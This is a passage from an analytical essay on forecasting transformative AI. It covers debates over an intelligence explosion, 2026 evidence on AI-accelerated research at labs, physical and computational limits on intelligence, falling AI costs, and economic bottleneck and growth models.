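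The newsletter writer natlikethat recounts in *Why there is no AGI* that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let its board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since two companies with billions of dollars at stake evidently found a date easier to work with than a declaration of AGI.

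In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the growth that an intelligence explosion would require. He points out that advocates of the hypothesis usually have in mind machines that exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude, or by as much as people exceed mice. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, it takes less than 18 months. Advocates therefore have to show that growth would stay extremely fast through many doublings, and evidence that it is fast now does not establish this.

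Thorstad cites world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population history, and the curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Thorstad also expects research to become harder as it progresses. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

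Yet hardware kept improving through that 18-fold fall because firms spent so much more on research. Automated researchers would be another way to increase the effort, and Thorstad accepts that they may have large advantages over human ones. Progress would accelerate only if the effort grew faster than the difficulty. The population forecast is also less damaging to the idea of a boundary than it looks. Sandberg quotes the view that a singularity in a model never happens in reality but foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime". Population growth did change regime in the 1970s, when it began to slow. The curve correctly implied that the old pattern could not last, even though it was useless for predicting 2026.

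Thorstad's argument works best against the most extreme version of the boundary. A lasting doubling in the pace of AI progress would be far smaller than a thousandfold explosion, but it would still invalidate any long-range forecast that assumed the old pace.

### What definitions do to dates

Forecasts for even a plain capability threshold can shift by decades when the wording changes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. Asking about the same milestone in different ways moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

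The 69-year gap between the survey's two medians seems to come largely from whether respondents pictured separate tasks or whole occupations. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together, and the gap is a reason to distrust both as dates for a boundary. Sarma and colleagues instead attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones.

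Both milestones are also much harder to reach than AGI, which needs only to match a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues define AGI differently, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. An analyst who treats the survey's 2047 as the date of AGI and changes the growth equation in that year confuses a harder capability threshold with an easier one and assumes that the economy responds at once.

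### The evidence from 2026

In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published far more data on whether AI is speeding up its own development, so the year is a good test of whether anyone can recognise a boundary at the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, the same rate given in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, so the November figure is not a new break in the trend. The rate before 2024 was about threefold a year. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no sign of one.

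If the growth in AI time horizons has accelerated, it did so a few years ago. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 on. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), Lee warned that this acceleration might be a statistical artefact and pointed to a model whose estimated horizon could lie anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

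METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a recent change. After eleven weeks of work inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores suggested a 1.9-fold increase in pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

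The estimate depends on how it is calculated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

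Anthropic had also set a threshold in advance. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July.

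The answer depends partly on which gains in speed count. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still below the threshold. Anthropic had a numerical definition and full access to its own records, but the two sides still could not establish whether it had crossed the boundary.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

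These statements can be reconciled. If each advance takes more research than the last, as Thorstad argues, a laboratory needs more and more help to keep up the same pace. AI could then be a major cause of progress even if the trend stays the same. The situation may also have changed by November, or Kavukcuoglu's wording may have been looser than the October report's.

Measurements of ordinary research work indicate lower capability than the benchmarks do. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents therefore still fail slightly more than half the time on tasks about a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that extrapolations from benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. The comparison with METR's figure is rough because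 the tasks and models differ, but other evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

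Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way the Celsius scale does. This is a further problem for any claim that capability is accelerating, because a steeper line on a chart need not mean faster progress. On METR's scale, for example, an increase from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than an increase from ten to twenty. A claim about a threshold is safer because it requires only that people can tell whether a system has passed a given test.

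This evidence bears mainly on two of the four boundaries. It makes it plausible that one company has crossed a capability threshold it chose itself, and it is fair evidence, though from a single year, that the company's rate of progress has changed. It is less clear whether the change will last. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone would fit a one-off jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on just a few recent models.

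The evidence has almost no bearing on economic growth. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue can rise that fast from a small base without visibly changing the growth of world output.

Forecasters probably can't see as far ahead as they once could. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or to 3 times. Five years would then bring anywhere from six and a half to fifteen years of progress at the old rate. The year's figures provide almost no evidence about points of no return, though the Indian Express reports that human researchers still control the process at Anthropic and use AI mostly as an assistant.

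### What makes a boundary useful in a forecast

Yudkowsky asked people who define the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest what makes that moment interesting, apart from its definition. A boundary is interesting to a forecaster if people can observe and date it, and if the variables in the model relate to one another differently afterwards.

Whether people can observe a boundary depends partly on who has the data. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking forecasts that assume AGI is far off: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are far more concrete than "AGI", but outsiders could test only the first themselves. They would have to rely on the laboratories to learn how much research AI has automated.

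How precisely people need to date a boundary depends on the forecast. The dispute over Anthropic's line is about a few months, which matters a great deal to a company deciding when to tighten its security but hardly at all to someone building scenarios for 2060. Hanson's growth modes are a harder case because economists identified the transitions only long after they happened. People living through the next one might need to see the economy double several times to be sure of it, although if it doubled every two months, that would take less than a year.

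The most important condition for a boundary is that the relationships between variables change after AGI, because that change is the reason to stop using the old model. For example, adding researchers may speed up progress now, but if AI takes over research, hiring people should make little difference and progress should depend on computing power instead. Analysts could check this by comparing companies with different numbers of staff and chips. If extra researchers still helped as much as before, the old model would still be usable, even if people called the new systems AGI.

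Sarma and colleagues' triggers might fail this test. When half of research is automated, the half that people do can still limit its pace. This may be why Anthropic's staff report being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, while the company improves its models only about twice as fast. Analysts can still use such a threshold if they treat the delay between crossing it and any change in growth as a separate unknown with its own range, instead of assuming that growth changes in the same year.

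## Limits from physics, computation and falling costs

The laws of physics will be the same after AGI as before it, so analysts can use them to set a ceiling on change. They can also look for a floor, an amount of change that will happen even if the best AI systems never improve. It is hard to find a ceiling low enough, or a floor high enough, to rule out scenarios that anyone takes seriously.

Genewein and colleagues argue that ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The constraints they list are fundamental physics, experiments that run in real time, the time and energy needed to move matter, imperfect measurement, computational complexity and logic.

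### Physical ceilings

Information cannot travel faster than light. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light covers 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022. A system can grow by adding chips, but its distant parts then have to wait for one another. A signal to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, or about 120 million H100 clock cycles.

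Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute, at about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound caps how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, which is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits for a one-kilogram ball with a radius of 10 centimetres. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. These limits are sound but too high to affect any scenario for this century.

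Landauer's principle is more relevant, because it concerns energy, which AI companies have to buy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs and keeps no record of which pair it received.

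At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 joules, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A data centre that draws one gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

To compare this with a real chip, we have to assume how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient processor must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one operation on 4-bit numbers. They expect this number to rise with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit operation would take 480 to 48,000 switches. If each switch erases one bit, a gigawatt allows between 7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^26 such operations a second. A gigawatt's worth of H100s performs about 1.4 × 10^21. The ceiling is 5,000 to 500,000 times what those chips achieve, and the hundredfold range comes entirely from the assumption about erasures.

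Ho and colleagues expect progress with CMOS, the technology used in today's chips, to stop well before that. A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to hold a bit reliably, and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Their central estimate is that energy efficiency can improve about 200-fold beyond the H100, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in each direction. Because the estimate is this uncertain and covers only one technology, it is useful as a forecast but not as a bound.

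Even the Landauer figure does not limit every design, because the principle applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out because they would require a very different design. Cooling the chip does not help on Earth, since the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cold chip saves. The principle also caps computation per joule, not total computation, so doubling the power supply can double the amount.

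### Limits from complexity and logic

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra item in a scheduling problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million. Extra hardware therefore helps very little with such problems without a better method.

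Computer scientists often don't know whether a better method exists. Many of the limits they rely on are conjectures, including the conjecture that P differs from NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Genewein and colleagues note that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of another conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. A forecaster who treats an unproved conjecture as a ceiling on ASI assumes that nobody, including ASI, will disprove it. The proved results mostly concern the worst case, and real problems are often much easier.

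Logic sets limits that no discovery can remove. The best known comes from the halting problem: no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. Suppose someone wrote such a program, H. They could then write a second program, D, which uses H to check whether a given program finishes when run on its own code. D loops forever if H outputs "finishes" and stops if H outputs "never finishes". When D runs on its own code, H's output must be wrong, so H cannot exist. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a related result, shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

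Both results rule out a method that works in every case, but programmers often prove that particular programs finish. An ASI that could not solve the halting problem might still check every piece of software that people care about.

### The theoretical upper end of intelligence

If intelligence itself has a maximum, that would be a more direct ceiling. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among Genewein's co-authors, proposed a definition under which it does. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

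Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about one in a million.

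Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every program that fits what it has observed, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. It explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward. A specialised program may still beat it on a particular task, because the score is a weighted average across tasks.

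The theory also shows how little evidence an ideal learner needs. Suppose the world is a program K bits long that prints a sequence of 0s and 1s. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. The predictor chooses whichever next bit is predicted by the programs with more total weight. When it is wrong, it discards every program that made the same mistake, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. After n mistakes, at most 2^(−n) is left. The true program is never discarded, so n cannot exceed K. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

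No predictor can do much better in general. If the 1,000 bits are coin tosses revealed one at a time, every predictor will get about half of them wrong on average. This limit applies to ASI too, because intelligence reduces the evidence needed to work something out but cannot replace evidence that nobody has collected.

AIXI is of little use as a guide to what machines will be able to do, however, because no computer can run it. It would have to know which programs eventually produce an output, which is the halting problem again. Some approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest improve extremely slowly. A gigawatt computer running at the Landauer limit for a year, using only one erasure per program, could get through all the programs up to about 122 bits long, roughly the length of 15 typed characters.

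Nobody can calculate the score for a person or a machine either, so the theory establishes that the scale has a maximum without showing how far below it people are. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Restricting the set of worlds would add assumptions about which ones matter.

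### Why growth cannot continue forever

Upper limits are most useful for checking projections that have no end date. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies one to economic growth. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

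Karnofsky's arithmetic is right. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply the economy by about 3.3 × 10^70. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, which gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, or about six of today's world economies per atom. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, because people cannot travel further than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years. The result is not sensitive to errors in the inputs, since a million times as many atoms would allow only about 700 more years of growth.

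In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky considers the objection that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more materials. The objection has some force, because GDP measures what people pay for things, and one song can be worth more than another without containing more atoms. The calculation therefore also depends on the premise that no atom can ever support as much value as today's entire world economy. That premise doesn't come from physics, though it is hard to imagine how it could be false.

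Energy use is a physical quantity, so a ceiling on it avoids this objection. People now use about 18 terawatts. If that grew tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year, then in about 400 years it would match the rate at which sunlight delivers energy to the Earth, and the planet would have to shed more than twice as much heat as it does now. Karnofsky cites a calculation that, at this growth rate, energy use would exceed the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

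All these dates are too remote to matter for a forecast that ends in 2100, but the limits become relevant if growth is much faster. The economy can double only about 232 times before it reaches one present-day world economy per atom. Hanson's next growth mode has a doubling time of between one month and four years, so it could last at most 19 to 930 years. If Karnofsky's premise holds, the economy cannot double every month for a generation, whatever ASI turns out to be like.

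### The floor under falling costs

Genewein and colleagues derive a floor from the cost of running a fixed workload, meaning a job that some AI system can already do. They estimate that each year better hardware cuts the price of computation by a factor of about 1.5 and better algorithms cut the amount of computation needed by a factor of about three. They round the combined 4.5-fold annual fall in cost down to fourfold. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and $950 in ten.

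This is why they expect much of today's cognitive work to become a commodity, as many handmade goods did once factories could make them. They call this change cognitive industrialization. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have already moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that have found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel letting users give themselves extra privileges. If anyone could repeat such work for a few dollars, software security would change a great deal for attackers as well as defenders.

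The evidence for falling prices is good. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked at models with published weights, which probably sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can offer them. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they found that algorithms accounted for a fall of about threefold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a faster overall fall of 13-fold a year.

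This may not last for ten years. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, the rate may settle near the fourfold technical trend. But if the rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion every two years, prices will fall about 4,300-fold over a decade, and the billion-dollar job will still cost more than $230,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for the lowest scores on the science test fell only 1.7-fold a year, which would amount to about 200-fold in ten years. A few years of data are not enough to tell which pattern will hold.

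Model size is also a physical reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to have a given ability. Ten years of hardware progress at 1.5-fold a year provides a 58-fold saving, so algorithms would have to provide the other 18,000-fold. If all of that came from shrinking the model, 100 billion parameters would have to become about 5.5 million. Shorter reasoning or better use of the chips could provide some of the saving, but 18,000-fold is a lot to expect.

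The cost of buying and running a chip can't fall below the cost of its electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. So even if the chips were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold unless they also became more energy-efficient.

Lower costs might not reach users either. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and while that lasts sellers can keep some of the savings. Investors may also be subsidising today's prices, in which case part of the recorded fall in prices does not reflect lower costs. Governments could restrict the use of AI, and a war could interrupt the supply of chips. Benchmark prices also exclude the cost of having people check the work, which may fall much more slowly.

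Where people compete, older AI abilities may be worth little however cheap they become. A company that defends its network with an old model may gain little from the low price if attackers use a better one. Keeping up with rivals can also become more expensive even as the price of a fixed ability collapses. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models was rising by 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

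The millionfold figure is thus a projection, and it assumes that research into efficiency continues after research into better models has stopped, although the same people often do both. A more cautious analyst could assume that the fourfold trend lasts only five years, which gives about a thousandfold fall, or that only hardware improves, which gives the 58-fold fall. Even a 58-fold fall would turn a $1,000 job into a $17 one, so the weaker assumption still rules out scenarios in which AI stays as expensive as it is now. If all progress stopped tomorrow, people would still have today's models, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

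### Which limits apply first

A correct upper limit can still be useless for forecasting. Genewein and colleagues, for example, conclude that ASI will never play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching through more possibilities than even a very advanced computer could handle. Yet a program on an ordinary phone can already beat the world champion, so knowing this limit in 1980 would not have helped anyone predict whether machines would overtake people at chess.

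The limit may be less firm than it looks, because the size of a game is a poor guide to the work needed to solve it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives checkers as an example of a solved game, in which no further improvement is possible. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved it in 2007 with about 10^14 calculations, because a proof can skip most of the positions.

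Genewein and colleagues explain that a useful negative result would have to show that a problem is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximate solution. Computer scientists have far fewer results of this kind than results about exact solutions alone. For many problems, it may only be possible to learn how good an approximation can be by finding it and running it.

The dates when current trends would reach each limit are a better guide to which limits matter. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. The table extends that trend from 2022, along with the growth rates used above.

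| Limit | Main assumption | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a five-year medical trial | No reliable early sign of success | Five years after the trial starts |
| Efficiency of CMOS chips | 200-fold improvement on the H100 | About 2043 |
| Landauer's principle | 480 to 48,000 erasures per operation | About 2055 to 2073 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | Energy use grows tenfold a century | In about 400 years |
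| Atoms in the galaxy | 2% growth, and at most one present-day world economy per atom | In about 8,100 years |

Slow experiments are by far the biggest limit. Researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, so they can run only two such trials in a row in a decade. ASI might choose better treatments to test, test hundreds at once, or discover a chemical in the blood that predicts survival. But someone would have to check that chemical against the records of patients who had lived or died, and for a new kind of treatment those records might not exist. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance less than the digital parts by 2030, though it adds that this would create strong incentives to speed up the physical parts.

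The delay would be more serious if AI trained on human writing can only recombine concepts that people already have, a possibility Genewein and colleagues discuss. They doubt that a model trained on nothing later than pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, AI research might advance no faster than experiments do. The hypothesis is speculative, and they think large groups of AI systems might surpass people even if it is true.

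Construction times also rule out some scenarios long before the supply of atoms does. In the hyperbolic equation that gives infinite income before the end of year 53, the economy grows from 1,000 to 10,000 times its starting size in the last three weeks before that point. The galaxy has plenty of atoms for that growth, but nobody can build power stations and factories so quickly.

This ceiling is lower than the ones from physics but less secure. Some duckweeds, tiny floating plants, double in about two days, so physics allows complex machinery to copy itself faster than the equation requires for most of that time. An analyst who uses today's construction times as a limit assumes that ASI will not learn to build things the way plants do.

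## Limits from economic bottlenecks

Economics may set a lower limit on output than physics does. If some essential work still needs people, an economy can run short of that work however capable its machines become. Economists look for this limit by letting AI capability go to infinity in a model of the economy and checking whether output stays finite.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that production requires a large number of tasks, all equally important at the start. If y(i) is the amount of task i that gets done, a standard formula for total output Y is

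Y = [average of y(i)^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, people use about s% more of it relative to the rest. When s is below 1, total spending on a task falls as it gets cheaper, because doing more of it helps little without more of everything else.

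Let every task start at 1, so that output is also 1. AI then takes over some of the tasks and performs an amount a of each, while a share h of tasks stays human, still at 1 each. Output becomes

Y = [(1 − h) a^((s−1)/s) + h]^(s/(s−1))

When s is below 1, the exponent on a is negative, so the AI term shrinks to zero as a goes to infinity. Output then approaches its maximum, Y = h^(−s/(1−s)).

With s at 0.5, the ceiling is 1/h, which is 2 if half of the tasks stay human and 20 if 5% do. If none do, output equals a and there is no ceiling. The average speed of a journey follows the same arithmetic. A traveller who covered half the distance in no time and the rest at their usual speed would only double their average speed. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in a. With half of the tasks still human, output reaches 1.8 when a is 10 and only 1.98 when a is 100.

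These figures assume that displaced workers stop working. If they all move into the remaining human tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/h times as much labour, and the ceiling rises to h^(−1/(1−s)).

| Share of tasks that stay human (h) | Elasticity (s) | Ceiling if displaced workers stop working | Ceiling if they move to human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
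| 5% | 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 160,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0% | any | none | none |

Analysts who use this method need to estimate h and s, but not what an ASI would want or how it would think. Both values are so uncertain that the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to the millions. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set s at 0.5, a value that traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If s is 1 or above, there is no ceiling, even if humans still do most tasks.

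A ceiling also limits how far the economy can grow rather than how fast. At 15% a year, output would take 21 years to rise twentyfold, so a ceiling at that level would rule out very little before the late 2040s.

### What computers suggest about bottlenecks

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the growth economist Chad Jones (2025) argued that growth depends less on the tasks people do well than on those that are essential and hard to improve, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links. His best evidence is spending on computers. Their share of US GDP rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s, then fell from 3% to 2% over the next 25 years. People were using vastly more computing power, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose.

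The formula gives the same result when s is below 1. If AI does half of the tasks and performs ten times as much of each, those tasks account for only 9% of spending. The other 91% goes to the tasks humans do, which are now scarce. This is why Jones doubts that AI must end up with all the income.

The computer figures are evidence about s but provide little evidence about h. Computers left much work that only people could do, and the worry is that AGI might not. Jones has spent a career studying the steady 2% growth of US incomes and admits to a bias towards expecting it to continue, but he still thinks AI will change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years.

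### Models in which machines can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let h shrink over time. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, a higher bar than matching a typical person at most cognitive tasks. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity of tasks that machines can do grows exponentially. Some tasks will always remain for people if human work includes tasks of unlimited complexity, but machines will eventually be able to do even the hardest task if the brain is a finite computer.

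Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with s at 0.5. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly today's rates. In two AGI scenarios, automation is complete after 20 years or five, and growth settles at 18% a year. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

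The 18% is long-run growth when machines can do everything, calculated as (A − ρ − δ)/η. A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, set at 0.5. Impatience, ρ, is 0.04, and the rate at which machines wear out, δ, is 0.1. η measures how reluctant people are to accept less now for more later, and is set at 2. This gives 0.36/2, or 18%, but if A were 0.4, growth would be 13%. The model applies these ordinary economic parameters to a world in which machines do all the work.

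Even full automation does not make output infinite at once, because the machines must first be built. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, automating every task doubles output in an economy with equal amounts of capital and labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, output rises elevenfold. They also prove that, under a wide class of assumptions about how households save, output on any given path of automation stays between what the original capital stock could produce and what the economy would produce if investment adjusted instantly. The upper limit becomes infinite when the last task is automated.

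Wages can collapse before all tasks are automated. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years, while people still do some tasks, because so many workers are competing for the few jobs left.

Natural resources could become the next bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that a fixed resource would eventually stop growth if it were as hard to replace as labour is in the bottleneck formula. They think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income and their share is not rising noticeably.

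They prefer a milder version in which land always earns the same share of income. Growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to factors the economy cannot accumulate. Today these are mainly labour and land, which earn about two-thirds of income, so progress of 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5%. If machines replaced labour, leaving only land with its 5% share, the same progress would support growth of 20%. A small fixed share therefore limits growth only weakly. However, the 5% figure comes from an economy in which labour was the scarce input, and land's share might rise if that changed.

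People might also keep h above zero by choice. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs", because society may reserve them for people even after machines can do them. They also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government first needs to intervene in year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost all of the economy's potential output.

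Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that such restraint would last. Companies and armies that keep slow human decision-makers would lose to rivals that do not, and somebody would be tempted to take the unused opportunity. Once people stop being essential, they argue, growth could rise towards the rate at which the world adds computing power, historically 20–30% a year. They assume that energy and other hardware will not limit this growth.

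They mainly study what this growth would be worth if it came with a risk of extinction. They compare a future of abundance with several in which AI takes over and pursues goals that conflict with people's. With realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to reduce the risk, and would often choose not to build such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. This conclusion can reverse only if well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer. Otherwise, even unlimited output has limited value, and faster growth does little to offset the risk of extinction.

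### GATE and the path to full automation

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, also models how the machines are built. Investment buys chips and research, which increase the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. The model covers both columns of the table above, in which displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or never work again.

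The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the model's default settings produce world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI points out that the gains still arrive over roughly a decade because AI keeps taking over more of the tasks that cause bottlenecks.

The 23% projection assumes that a benevolent planner runs the world economy. In *GATE*, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. Epoch AI compares this with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and explains that the planner invests so much because the potential gain is about $50 trillion a year, the world's total pay. Real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and cannot be sure that automation will succeed. *GATE* has optional settings to account for each of these problems, and both reduce investment.

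*GATE*'s setting for uncertainty shows why h is so hard to estimate. The planner considers several possible curves linking computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do. All of them coincide at first, and then some level off before automation is complete. The planner cannot tell which curve is right from data on the stretch they share. Real forecasters have the same problem, but in *GATE* the true curve is always the one that reaches full automation. The model is therefore better suited to studying how the economy might reach h = 0 than whether it will.

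### Three scenarios to 2030

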